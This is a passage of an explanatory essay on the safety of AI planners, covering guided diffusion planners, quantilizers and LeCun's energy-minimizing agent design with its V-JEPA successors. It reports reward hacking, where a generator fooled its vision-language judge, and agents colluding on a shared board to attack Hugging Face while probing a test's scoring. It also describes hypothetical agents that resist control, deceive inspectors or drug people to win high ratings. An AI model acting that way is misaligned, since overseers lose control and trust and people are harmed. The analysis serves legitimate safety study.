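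One commenter thought this was the wrong test and tried another on StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator that does not use diffusion. It turns random numbers into pictures, and setting all those numbers to zero gives the most typical input. When the commenter did this, StyleGAN2-ADA produced an ordinary face.

Another commenter objected that the most typical output isn't what anyone wants from a powerful system. Someone who asks for a really good essay wants the one that does best by some measure of quality, whereas the essay with the highest probability under a language model is often a single word, or the same word repeated. To produce the good essay, the system needs a measure of quality that stays accurate under a hard search for high scores, and such a measure is much harder to learn than what typical essays look like.

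### Cannell's answer

Cannell replied that diffusion models don't search for the highest score. An image model combines a generator that has learned what realistic images look like with a judge that recognizes whether an image fits the request. More computing power for the generator makes the images more realistic, and more for the judge makes them fit the request better. Neither change produces the most face-like image. Cannell proposed that a planner could work the same way, by sampling realistic plans on the condition that they meet a target. He wasn't sure at first whether anyone had tried this, although Janner and colleagues had published Diffuser earlier that year.

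His claim was about how such a planner fails. He did not claim that it avoids agency, and his list of the parts of the system that designers could scale up began with "the agent optimizing the world".

In Cannell's analogy, a grotesque face corresponds to a plan that makes no physical sense and achieves nothing, which he considered harmless. He thought his critics should worry instead about the dangerous failure, which is like asking for a picture of a happy person and getting a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse. It happens when a very strong generator works with a judge too weak to tell good plans from bad ones. Cannell was hopeful even about this failure. Networks could recognize images at a superhuman level well before they could generate realistic ones, so he expected judging plans to be easier than making them.

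The history of image models supports only part of this. Those recognition results came from ordinary images, while the judge in a guided planner has to be accurate on plans that the system found by following the judge's own score. Unrealistic plans are also probably not always harmless. A robot carries out the start of a plan before it reaches the impossible part, so a robot with a plan to drive through a wall could crash into it. But that would be an ordinary accident, and Grace's essay was about catastrophes.

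One critic granted that a face model without guidance doesn't push towards a score, but pointed out that guidance does. It trades the score off against staying close to the training data, as in Diffuser's formula. Cannell remarked that giving more weight to the judge in a diffusion planner produces plans that are rated higher but are increasingly unrealistic. So both sides accepted that the strength of guidance can vary, and much depends on how high someone sets it.

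### Three plans and one wrong score

Suppose a planner can produce three plans. The ordinary plan has a base probability of 0.90 and a score of 0, and the better plan has a base probability of 0.0999 and a score of 2. The harmful plan has a base probability of 0.0001, but the judge wrongly gives it a score of 10, when its true value is −10. Guidance multiplies each base probability by exp(w × score), where w is the guidance strength, and rescales the results to add up to one.

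| Guidance strength w | Share of the harmful plan | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 57% | 6.12 | −5.35 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 10.00 | −10.00 |

A little guidance (w = 0.5) makes the planner choose the better plan more often and raises the average true value. Somewhere between w = 0.5 and w = 1, the result becomes very bad. Without guidance, the harmful plan is 9,000 times less likely than the ordinary one, but guidance multiplies its relative odds by exp(10w), which makes the two plans equally likely at about w = 0.91. An engineer who watched only the score would see it improve steadily throughout.

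The harmful plan in this example is realistic. The generator produces it one time in ten thousand without guidance, so staying close to the data does not rule it out. It is therefore Cannell's own danger case, and it can arise without an especially powerful generator if the judge makes one large error about something the generator already does on rare occasions. If the base probability were exactly zero, no value of w could select the plan.

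Several things make real planners less fragile than the example in the table. The simplest is a cap on the score. With a cap of 3, the harmful plan's share is 0.12 per cent at w = 1 and 0.63 per cent at w = 2. Another is to pick the best of a fixed number of unguided samples, as Diffusion Veteran does. This protects only when the number of samples is small. The harmful plan appears and is chosen about 1 per cent of the time with 100 samples, but 63 per cent of the time with 10,000.

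In practice, guidance also follows the slope of the score from wherever the half-finished plan is, so it may never come near a rare, harmful plan that lies far from the common ones. In that case, the harmful plan's share stays below the formula's prediction. But the same approximation can lead the sampler to places where there are no data. Engineers usually choose w by running the robot and watching what it does, which catches the problem only if the harm is visible in tests rather than later or somewhere else.

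### What strong guidance does to images and plans

Some of the clearest measurements come from image generation. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI guided an image model with a classifier and varied the strength of the guidance. The model already took the name of the object to draw as an input, and guidance pushed it further towards that object. Their measures included the Inception Score, which is high when a separate network confidently recognizes the objects in the images and the images cover many kinds of object. The Fréchet distance compares the whole set of generated images with real ones, and lower is better. Recall estimates how much of the variety of the real images the generated ones cover.

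| Guidance strength | Inception Score | Fréchet distance | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 10.9 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 187 | 4.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 284 | 9.1 | 0.32 |

The Inception Score kept rising, while the Fréchet distance improved and then worsened, much as the true value did in the three-plan example. The images became less varied, but precision, an estimate of the share that look realistic, rose from 0.69 without guidance to 0.88 at strength 10. This is good evidence for Cannell's picture of a guided diffusion model, at least when the judge is accurate on its subject and the generator has plenty of data.

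The classifier can be wrong even about finished images. When Dhariwal and Nichol used guidance at strength 1 on a model that did not receive the object's name, the classifier gave the final images about a 50 per cent chance of showing the right object, but a person could see that they didn't.

Reinforcement learning optimizes for a score more strongly than guidance does, because it changes the generator itself. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Kevin Black, Michael Janner and colleagues, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to raise various scores. Three of them, Janner, Yilun Du and Sergey Levine, had also worked on Diffuser. When the score rewarded images that are hard to compress, the generator eventually produced noise instead of meaningful images. In another experiment, the generator had to draw a given number of animals, and a vision-language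 model (a network that answers questions about pictures) scored the results. The generator learned to write something that resembled the number into the picture, which fooled the vision-language model.

The noise fits Cannell's harmless case, since nobody would mistake it for a success. The pictures with numbers written in them are closer to his danger case, because they are coherent and satisfy the judge but are not what the designers asked for. Both came from the same method, so whether a diffusion model fails harmlessly or dangerously seems to depend a lot on which mistakes its judge makes.

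Black and colleagues had no general solution, so they looked at the images and kept the last version of the model before the quality visibly dropped. *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (2025), by Sunwoo Kim and colleagues, leaves the generator unchanged. Their method denoises a group of images in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the others, so that the finished images follow the guidance formula more closely than they would with ordinary guidance. This deals with errors in the sampling but not in the judge, because at w = 1 a perfect sampler would still pick the harmful plan 57 per cent of the time.

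Research on planners has concentrated on plans that a robot can't carry out. In 2023, Kyowoon Lee and colleagues proposed a test for such plans in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis by Automatic Detection of Infeasible Plans*. They add noise to a finished plan, denoise it and measure how far it has moved. A plan that resembles the data should return to roughly where it was, while an infeasible plan should move a long way. In 2025, Lee and Jaesik Choi traced most infeasible plans to inaccurate guidance that pulls a plan away from the region where real trajectories lie. Their method, Local Manifold Approximation and Projection, finds recorded trajectories similar to the half-finished plan, works out the directions in which they vary, and moves the plan back onto the flat surface those directions define.

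These remedies reduce the kind of failure Cannell called harmless. They don't stop a planner from producing a feasible plan with bad consequences, because such a plan would return to its place after the noise and already lies on the surface. This hardly matters for a robot in a maze, where a feasible path to the goal is nearly always a good one, but it would matter for a planner whose feasible plans could do serious harm.

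### Quantilizers and human-like plans

One of Cannell's critics raised a dilemma about the base distribution. A system that only reproduces what humans would do can work faster than they do, but it will repeat their mistakes and won't find plans that no human would have thought of. If the designers add a search for high scores to get past that limit, they bring back the problem with the judge.

A quantilizer is an attempt at a compromise, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It takes a base distribution over actions, such as what a human might do, ranks the actions by expected score, and samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it samples from the best hundredth of the base distribution. An action then becomes at most 1/q times more likely than it was before, and so, for any harm that one can write as a non-negative cost,

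expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The bound holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is. In the three-plan example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses the harmful plan 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1 per cent of the time, however high the judge scores it. Guidance at w = 1 makes the same plan about 5,700 times more likely, and a higher score would increase that further. Guided diffusion planners therefore lack the quantilizer's guarantee, though capping the score would give them a similar one. If no two scores differ by more than R, guidance can make a plan at most exp(wR) times more likely.

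The critic thought even the quantilizer's version was unsatisfactory, because a human-like distribution contains harmful actions. A human might, for instance, try to build a powerful AI that maximizes some score, and that plan would probably rate highly. A one-in-a-hundred chance of choosing a harmful plan is also high for a system that acts repeatedly. Over 100 independent choices like the one in the example, the system would have a 63 per cent chance of choosing a harmful plan at least once.

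Cannell replied that the base distribution need not come from humans. A planner could learn from rollouts, which are simulated runs inside a learned model of the world, and he thought this case more relevant to later, more advanced systems. This would remove the limit on which plans the planner can generate. But the argument for expecting mild failures was that plans would resemble familiar ones, and rollouts are only as familiar as the behaviour used to generate them.

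### Unfamiliar plans and the judge

The critic also argued that staying close to the data works for faces because faces are common in the data, but that a planner would have to go far from anything people have done before to get results that would seem strange today, such as most good futures. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, then guided towards faces, would produce poor or nightmarish results. Nobody in the exchange tried this. Diffuser did go a little beyond its data when it joined two straight paths into a V, though each half of the V resembled paths in the data.

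Cannell agreed that the generator would have to learn new things, and said that designers would retrain it on its own rollouts. He added that if the planner learns to predict its own choices, its base distribution drifts towards the target as a side effect. He thought designers could adjust for this but didn't explain how.

The size of the drift follows from the guidance formula. Suppose the designers use guided plans as the training data for the next version of the planner, and the new version learns them perfectly. After one round, the base distribution is proportional to p × exp(wJ), where J is the judge's score. Guiding the new planner with the same strength multiplies it by exp(wJ) again, and after k rounds the result is proportional to

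p × exp(k × w × J).

With w = 0.5 in the three-plan example, the harmful plan's share is 1.3 per cent after the first round, 57 per cent after the second and 99.99 per cent after the fourth. No single round uses strong guidance, but each version only has to stay close to the one before it, so the original data stop constraining the planner. Adding fresh recordings of real behaviour in every round would slow the drift, as would correcting the judge along the way.

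Cannell answered several objections mainly by saying that developers could correct the judge. He called it a strawman to assume that the judge stays fixed while the generator improves, since developers could retrain both together. The critic replied that even perfectly conscientious human judges aren't enough, because people can mistake a bad outcome for a good one, and it is hard to tell in advance whether a plan will lead to a good outcome. The critic said that for a really difficult task, the designers would have to make deceiving the judges at least as hard as doing the task, or they would get a Potemkin village, a result that only looks like success.

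Cannell asked why an AI would generate Potemkin villages unless it was trying to deceive people, and he proposed testing for deception by first running the system inside a sealed simulation. But a guided planner can generate them without intending to deceive anyone. The image generator that wrote numbers into its pictures did this on a small scale, because those pictures got high scores. A simulation would still help catch plans whose harm shows up inside it, if people can recognize that harm.

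The two sides also had different designs in mind. Cannell was thinking of a network that learns to plan as a whole, as he believes the brain does. He took his critics to be imagining a world model and a utility function joined by an explicit search algorithm. He was right that the two designs can behave differently with the same computing power. The table above still applies to his design if it weights plans by a judge's score, as guided diffusion planners do.

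### Dangerous plans without a dangerous planner

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the danger comes from plans themselves, not from something murky about "agents" or self-awareness. By "plans" he means sequences of actions that push the world into a state that is very hard to reach. His argument would apply even if Cannell were right about the planner.

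The thought experiment in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is to draw a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter ones more likely. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as building a fast-running software copy of a human brain. Bensinger expects that pressing a button to carry it out would very probably kill everyone, even though no agent chose the plan.

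*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an essay in dialogue form, gives a reason why successful plans might be like this. Most plans that could cure cancer or build a moon base involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources ignore human values because those values take a lot of information to specify. The essay also imagines a slightly too optimistic researcher who would inspect the plans and discard the unfriendly ones. The researcher would be another judge, this time a human one, and this works as long as the researcher can tell which plans are unfriendly.

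Bensinger's experiment has the same mathematical form as guidance. Drawing a plan on the condition that it succeeds gives

p(plan | success) ∝ p(plan) × P(success | plan),

so everything depends on p. Bensinger uses a distribution that favours short plans and knows nothing about people. A diffusion planner starts from its training data, and recorded human behaviour contains far more co-operation than a random string of instructions does.

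How much this helps depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless plans among those that achieve the ambitious goal. Suppose a planner gives successful harmless plans a total probability of one in a billion and successful harmful plans one in a hundred million. Almost everything it generates is ordinary, but if someone accepts only plans that succeed, 91 per cent of them will be harmful. With the two probabilities swapped, 9 per cent will be. Nobody knows what the ratio would be for a planner trained on human data, and there may be no human data near the goals Bensinger has in mind. His argument doesn't prove that an ambitious diffusion planner would be dangerous, but showing that the planner's typical outputs are harmless wouldn't refute it.

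The concern about conditioning on success is weaker for modest goals. A robot that folds shirts can draw on many recorded successes, nearly all of them harmless, so conditioning on success doesn't lead it to strange plans. Cannell and his critics disagreed about superhuman systems, so evidence from maze and kitchen tasks can't settle their dispute.

### Objectives that end with the output

Around the same time, an online post offered another defense of generative models, one that didn't involve a judge. It argued that the ordinary way of training text and image models is safe even for superhuman intelligence, because the training objective is generative and episodic. "Generative" means that it rewards only outputs like those in the training data, and "episodic" means that nothing after the current output counts.

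The post imagines a very capable model writing code. The model infers that hostile code spreading over the internet could help it predict text better in the future, and that a virus in pesticide control systems would increase the number of insects in the world. The post argues that these two facts have equally little effect on the model's behaviour, because training never rewarded either result. Texts that attack their readers' computers are very rare in the data, and nobody runs the model's code during training, so an attack could never improve its training score.

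This combines parts of the imitation, no-persistence and training theses, and applies to both diffusion models like DALL·E 2 and autoregressive ones like GPT-3. Its weakest part is the post's prediction that the generative objective would be hard to replace because it lets developers learn from huge amounts of easily collected data. Developers kept the objective but added reinforcement learning after the generative training. With Physical Intelligence's RECAP, for example, a robot carries out its own actions during training and learns from whether they succeed.

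A commenter agreed with the post's main point but thought diffusion planners might be an exception. A planner refines all the parts of a plan until they fit together, so a very strong one could work out the consequences of an early action far into the future. Its objective would not specifically encourage this, but the ability might develop as the planner got better at making consistent plans. The planner might then suffer from goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that matched the intended one during training and pursues it in new situations where the two differ. The post's author, who had never heard of planning by diffusion, replied that a diffusion model for text still has the objective of producing short texts like those in its training data.

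Contrary to the usual suggestion, the commenter argued that generating the whole output together would make long-range planning *more* likely. There is some support for this in Diffuser, whose first step in a maze depends on a goal hundreds of steps away. But the commenter also doubted that an autoregressive model would generalize so far beyond its training data, and offered no experiment to support this. The walking-robot experiments did not directly test whether the two kinds of model differ in this way, but the autoregressive Trajectory Transformer did slightly better in them than Diffuser.

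## LeCun's objective-driven architecture and planning by energy minimization

Cannell expected diffusion planners to fail mildly because they sample plans that resemble their data. Yann LeCun's proposed design lacks that protection because it searches for the lowest-energy plan. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and has since started AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence).

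In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) presented the design as a way to build autonomous agents. The agent chooses its actions by minimizing energy, so the design does not support the claim that energy minimization avoids agency.

LeCun started by asking why people can learn a skill with much less practice than machines. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of attempts to learn that taking a bend too fast causes a skid. He argues that people already have a model of how the world works, so they can foresee the skid without trying it. He wanted to give machines the same ability.

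### The parts of the agent

A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings. A world model predicts how that state will change if the agent takes a given series of actions. It predicts in a learned representation that leaves out irrelevant detail, so a model for driving could predict where the next car will be without predicting how every leaf beside the road will move. An actor proposes the actions, and a short-term memory stores past and predicted states with their costs.

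A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun also calls energy. In a diffusion model, energy measures how unlikely an output is. Here it measures how bad a situation is for the agent, and LeCun compares it to discomfort. The total for a state s is

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

where the IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, the TC terms make up the critic, and the u's and v's are weights.

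Designers build in the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. For a robot, it might rise with overheating, hard collisions or a low battery. LeCun also suggests drives to stand up, explore and seek human company, and an aversion to people's pain. He wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour.

The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost that a state will lead to later. A robot far from its charger may have no intrinsic cost yet because its battery is full, but the critic can learn that this situation often ends with an empty battery. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state from memory, compares the critic's prediction with the intrinsic cost that followed, and adjusts the critic to reduce the error.

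The last part, the configurator, prepares the others for the current task, partly by setting the weights in the cost formula. LeCun leaves open how it would learn to do this.

### One planning episode

Suppose a gripper at position 0 has to reach position 6. Each action moves it some distance along a line, and a state's cost is its squared distance from 6. The actor first proposes two moves of 1. The world model predicts positions 1 and 2, and the cost module returns 25 and 16, a total of 41. A longer first move would lower both costs, but a longer second move only the last one, so a gradient step on the total changes the first move more. With a step size of 0.1, the moves become 2.8 and 1.8. The predicted positions become 2.8 and 4.6, and the total falls to 12.2.

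The actor can repeat this adjustment until the total stops falling, but suppose it stops here. The agent then carries out the first move and replans, as Diffuser does. If the gripper slips and reaches 2.3 instead of 2.8, the next plan starts from 2.3. The memory stores the states and their costs. Control engineers have long replanned after each move in this way, and they call it model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost function.

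LeCun calls this slow planning Mode 2. In Mode 1, a policy network picks an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or the cost. The agent can train this network to copy the actions it found in Mode 2, much as a driver learns with practice to steer without thinking about each turn of the wheel.

LeCun prefers giving an agent an objective to programming its behaviour, because programmed behaviour can fail when conditions change, whereas an agent with an objective can find another way to meet it. This ability to adapt is very close to agency as Kenton and colleagues define it. The no-persistence and training theses don't fit his design either, because the intrinsic cost persists from one plan to the next and the critic learns from costs that the agent's own actions caused.

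### Moving a robot towards a picture

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner built from some of these parts. LeCun, then at Meta, was a co-author. The planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, has a learned world model and a search over actions, but no intrinsic cost, critic or configurator. Its only goal is to make the scene in front of the robot match a picture.

The encoder network in V-JEPA 2-AC turns an image into an array of numbers. It learned to do this by predicting hidden parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video. A second network, with about 300 million parameters, then learned how the array changes when a robot arm moves. It trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating an arm by remote control. Some attempts failed, and nothing in the training marked which had succeeded. As with Diffuser, no training signal depended on the results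 of the planner's own actions.

To set a task, an operator gives the robot a photograph of the result. The encoder turns the photograph into an array z_g. For a candidate sequence of actions, the second network predicts the array ẑ that the camera image would produce afterwards, and the energy is the distance between the two:

E(actions) = sum of |ẑ − z_g| over all entries.

The planner searches for low-energy actions with the cross-entropy method. It draws candidates from a bell curve for each number in an action, such as how far to move sideways or how wide to open the gripper. It keeps the candidates with the lowest energy, refits the curves to them, and draws again. After several rounds, it uses the centres of the curves as its plan, and the robot executes the first action before replanning.

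In a timed comparison, the planner drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, so it evaluated 8,000 imagined actions for every one it carried out. This took 16 seconds on a single graphics card. In Demski's terms, the robot performs selection inside a control loop.

Assran and colleagues also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because longer ones were rare in the recordings and the network was less likely to predict their results correctly. The limit makes it harder for the search to exploit the model's errors. It gives a minimizer a little of the protection that a sampler gets from staying near its training data.

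Assran and colleagues tested the planner on robots in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory and compared the planner with Octo, a model that imitates recorded behaviour. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
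| Reach while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Reach while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner did at least as well as the imitator on every task. But for picking and placing, people gave it two intermediate pictures as well as the final goal, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. By choosing these pictures, people did the long-range planning. The planner took four actions toward the first picture, ten toward the second and four toward the final goal. At 16 seconds of computing per action, the whole task took about five minutes.

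Assran and colleagues also tried the same search with Cosmos, a diffusion-based video generator, in place of their own world model. This took four minutes per action. In the laboratory where they compared the two, the robot reached a position in 80 per cent of trials with Cosmos but never picked and placed an object. Diffuser generates the plan itself by diffusion, whereas here diffusion only predicts what would happen, and a separate search chooses the action.

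In this comparison, each plan was only one action long, so there was no sequence to generate as a whole. The robot still chose each action by searching over predicted effects. Any agency it has must come from that search, and a longer plan would only let it look further ahead.

Kenton and colleagues' test applies naturally to the planner's sensitivity to camera position. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well in all their experiments. When the robot's base is out of view, the network can't reliably predict which way a command will move the arm in the picture. Replanning corrects some of the resulting errors, but the weights are fixed, so the planner doesn't learn the new relation between commands and movements. Although it responds readily to a change of goal, it adapts poorly to some changes in what its actions do.

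### Longer plans in 2026

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) called the results of two earlier planners of this kind promising but still limited. JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is LeCun's name for models that predict learned representations instead of pixels. Long plans are hard for such models because errors accumulate with each prediction and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

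One remedy is to plan at several timescales. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), one planner looks far ahead and sets the intermediate goals, which people had supplied in 2025, and another chooses the movements. Given a single picture of the final result, the system used a real robot arm to pick and place a cup in 70 per cent of trials and a box in 60 per cent. The single-level V-JEPA 2-AC planner failed under the same conditions.

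Five researchers affiliated with AMI Labs, including LeCun, built a planner based on the same idea (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026, *H-JEPA*). Each level has its own learned representation. The top level looks for a coarse plan that ends near the goal, and the states it predicts along the way become goals for the level below. The lowest level outputs the movements. Every level searches by gradient descent, as in the gripper example.

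In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18 per cent of trials with a one-level planner and 73 per cent with a three-level one. A fourth level lowered this to 63 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues searched with only the lowest level of the three-level model, using the top level's measure of distance to the goal, the robot succeeded in only 22 per cent of trials. Most of the improvement in this maze therefore required dividing the task into shorter ones. A three-level planner did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough data to train it. The reported real-robot tests used recordings, so no robot carried out the plans.

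The higher levels lose detail. In the maze, they keep the robot's position but lose most of the information about its legs. In another simulation, an object moves independently of the robot and sometimes jumps to a random place. Its position is hard to predict far ahead, and it fades from the higher levels' representations. Losing detail reduces the computation needed for planning, but it could be a problem for a safety rule about that object. The top level could plan a path through the object, and only the lower levels would have the information to avoid a collision.

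In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and other former colleagues of LeCun at Meta (2026) trained world models with up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. As they used more computing power, prediction error fell predictably and planning success rose. When they used the models to search for actions that would move an object to its goal, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping. Smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. The goal was the same in every case, so how carefully a robot handles objects can depend on how well its model predicts as well as on its goal.

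Both *H-JEPA* and *RoboJEPA* plan by minimizing distances to goals or subgoals. Neither planner's objective contains an intrinsic cost or a penalty for harm, so we can't infer from their success rates whether the part of LeCun's design meant to make it safe would work.

### Goals and guardrails

LeCun wants to make AI systems safe by controlling what they can do. He says a system should have goals and be able to do nothing except pursue them within guardrails that its builders put in. Meta's summary of the 2022 design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, lists breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour among the intrinsic costs.

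The phrase "can do nothing except" is too strong for the 2022 formula, which adds costs together. Suppose a robot can fetch a cup by a short route close to a person or by a long route away from them. The short route has a task cost of 2 and a ten per cent chance of a collision, which has a harm cost of 50, so its average harm cost is 5. The long route has a task cost of 10 and no harm cost. If harm has a weight of 1, the totals are 7 and 10, and the robot takes the short route. If harm has a weight of 2, the totals are 12 and 10, and it takes the long one. A guardrail of this kind discourages harm without ruling it out, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the expected harm.

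A builder could instead rule out the short route by forbidding any route with predicted harm, but the robot would still have to predict which routes are dangerous. The most likely future on the short route is that nothing happens, and a world model that predicts only this future gives the route a harm of zero. The total is then 2 whatever weight the builder chooses, and the rule would not exclude the route either. LeCun's design therefore needs a world model that can represent several possible futures. Meta's example is a driver who slows down at a crossing in case another car fails to stop. RoboJEPA predicts only one future for each sequence of actions.

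Limits on the actions themselves are much easier to guarantee. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner searches only movements of up to about 13 centimetres, so it can't choose a longer one, however low its energy would be. This guardrail holds by construction, although Assran and colleagues introduced it for accuracy. But it guarantees little about outcomes, because a 13-centimetre movement can knock over a glass, and twelve in a row can carry the arm more than a metre and a half.

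The configurator can also weaken the intrinsic cost. That cost is supposed to be unchangeable, but the configurator sets the weights of its terms, and a penalty with a weight near zero has almost no effect. Builders could protect the weights of the most important terms, but this would not help in Mode 1, in which the agent acts without evaluating the cost. A policy network that has copied safe plans will probably act safely in familiar situations, but it may not in unfamiliar ones, and nothing checks its actions first. The agent could run every Mode 1 action through the world model before acting, but it would lose some of the speed that makes Mode 1 useful.

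In a public exchange with LeCun in February 2026, Yoshua Bengio defended his idea of a predictor without goals but conceded that people could use one to build an agent. They would have to add very little. V-JEPA 2-AC's world model only predicts what a camera will see, but it becomes part of a goal-directed robot once someone adds a goal image, a measure of distance from that goal and a search over actions. LeCun considers this the purpose of building a world model, whereas Bengio's safety guarantee does not extend to it. They disagree about which part of a system should make it safe, but neither relies on how the system generates its outputs.

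### LeCun on the agents of 2026

LeCun thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of agent. According to *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated* in The Indian Express, he objects that agents built on language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, and asks how such a system could plan. On this view, unsafe agents need a better world model and an explicit objective, and these would make them more fully agents in the sense used here.

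In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said such incidents are entirely preventable. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain agents.

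He has a good case about the sandboxes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack.

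But nobody had asked the agents to set up a message board or attack another company. METR concluded that they seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to find out how the test's scoring program worked. LeCun's description is accurate only if "what they've been asked to do" means getting a good score by any available method. In that case, the agents pursued an objective in a way its designers had not intended, and an energy-minimizing agent with a badly written objective could do the same. LeCun would presumably answer that his agents would have guardrails in the objective itself, but someone would still have to solve the problem of writing them.

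### Who can write the intrinsic cost?

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent controllable or kind. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AI and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how it would work. He thinks the design could lead to a kind AI, since the human brain shows that some set of innate drives can produce kindness. But LeCun's paper describes the intrinsic cost in a few sentences and gives no detailed argument that an agent driven by it would behave well.

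Byrnes argues that some of the drives LeCun suggests make an agent harder to control. An agent with a cost for a low battery has a reason to make sure it can always recharge. If people might refuse to let it, it could charm them into agreeing, or arrange things so that it no longer needs their permission. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons. Byrnes is applying instrumental convergence, the general argument that an agent, whatever it wants, will usually find it useful to have resources, stay switched on and keep its goals from changing.

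Byrnes argues that leaving these drives out may not be a solution, because an agent may need curiosity to learn well, and because the same reasons arise from goals that we would want it to have, such as designing a better solar cell. He also considers the reply that human assistants feel hunger and pain too, and cooperate if people treat them well. He points out that most humans have other motives as well, such as friendship and respect for norms, and that someone without those motives may cooperate only as long as it benefits them.

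LeCun has argued elsewhere that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. Byrnes could accept this, because in his argument the agent seeks control as a means to some other goal. How far the argument applies to a system depends on how far ahead the system can plan. A robot that plans one action ahead to match a photograph can't discover the advantages of controlling its own charger, but a planner that looks months ahead might. So might a critic that had learned which situations lead to low costs later.

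The social drives have a different problem. LeCun doesn't say how the agent would detect human joy or pain, so Byrnes imagines a plausible method. People watch videos of what the robot sees and rate each frame on whether the humans nearby are happy, praising the robot or in pain. The designers train a network to predict these ratings, freeze it and put it into the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then describes an agent that straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, until they deliriously praise it for keeping the drip on. The network might rate this scene very highly. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the agent not to do this, though he doesn't say it certainly would.

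The agent would depend on the rating network to evaluate scenes, and on the critic to evaluate plans, that are unlike any in their training. The agent's own search would tend to find both networks' mistakes. Byrnes imagines an agent that likes videos of happy people and discovers, while editing one, that a certain texture makes the rating absurdly high. The edited video would look wonderful to the agent, and a plan that exploited an error in the critic would look like a brilliant idea.

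More search makes this worse. If all plans are equally good and the critic's estimates of their costs have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 10 estimates is on average about 1.5 below the true cost. The lowest of 8,000, the number of candidates that V-JEPA 2-AC's planner evaluated for each action, is about 3.8 below it. These underestimates do no harm when the plans are equally good, but if the errors are larger for unfamiliar plans, the search will favour them, including bad ones.

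Designers can retrain a critic that makes such mistakes, as Cannell suggested for the judge in a diffusion planner, but LeCun's intrinsic cost has to stay fixed. This rule keeps the agent's drives from drifting. It would also preserve any errors the designers built in, unless they replaced the whole module.

Byrnes expects readers to object that LeCun wrote a vision paper, which naturally leaves details for later. He replies that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and gave only a few vague sentences on whether it would care about people, nobody would treat that question as one detail among many. He thinks people should stop all other work on such a project until they have solved this problem.

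LeCun sees safety as ordinary engineering. He has compared AI to turbojets, cars and rockets, which engineers made reliable through continual refinement rather than by solving a single "safety problem" in advance. This seems right for robots that move cups around, because a dropped cup does little harm and is easy to notice. The comparison is weaker for the agent that Byrnes has in mind because, unlike a jet engine, an agent that gains from keeping its goals could have a reason to hide flaws in them from its inspectors.

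### Reading the plan before the robot acts

According to one early online commentary on LeCun's paper, explicit planning has a safety advantage. It is hard to find out why a policy network picks a particular action, but a planner like LeCun's chooses an action because its world model predicted that the action would lead to a low-cost state. An inspector could in principle look up the predicted state and its cost.

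The experiments give this some support. Assran and colleagues calculated V-JEPA 2-AC's energy for many possible movements in a reaching task and plotted the results. The movement with the lowest energy was in the right direction but only about half as long as the one that would have matched the goal picture. The plot showed what the planner was going to do and how it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained extra networks, called decoders, to turn *H-JEPA*'s predicted states back into images, which show the robot's planned positions in the maze.

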